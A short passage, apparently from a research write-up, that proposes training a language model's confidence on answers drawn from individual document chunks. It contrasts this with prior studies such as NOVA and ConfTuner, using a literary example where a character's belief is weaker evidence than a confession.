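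All four training studies scored answers to whole questions, and none merged answers from separate chunks. NOVA's training on noisy passages came closer, but the model read all the passages together. A chunk-level version could apply ConfTuner's loss to the answer from each chunk, labelled by whether it is right for the whole document. The loss would then penalize the model for stating 95% confidence in "Miss Havisham", even though the chapter supports that answer. With enough such examples, the model might learn that a character's belief is weaker evidence than a confession, which the Jerry examples don't teach.
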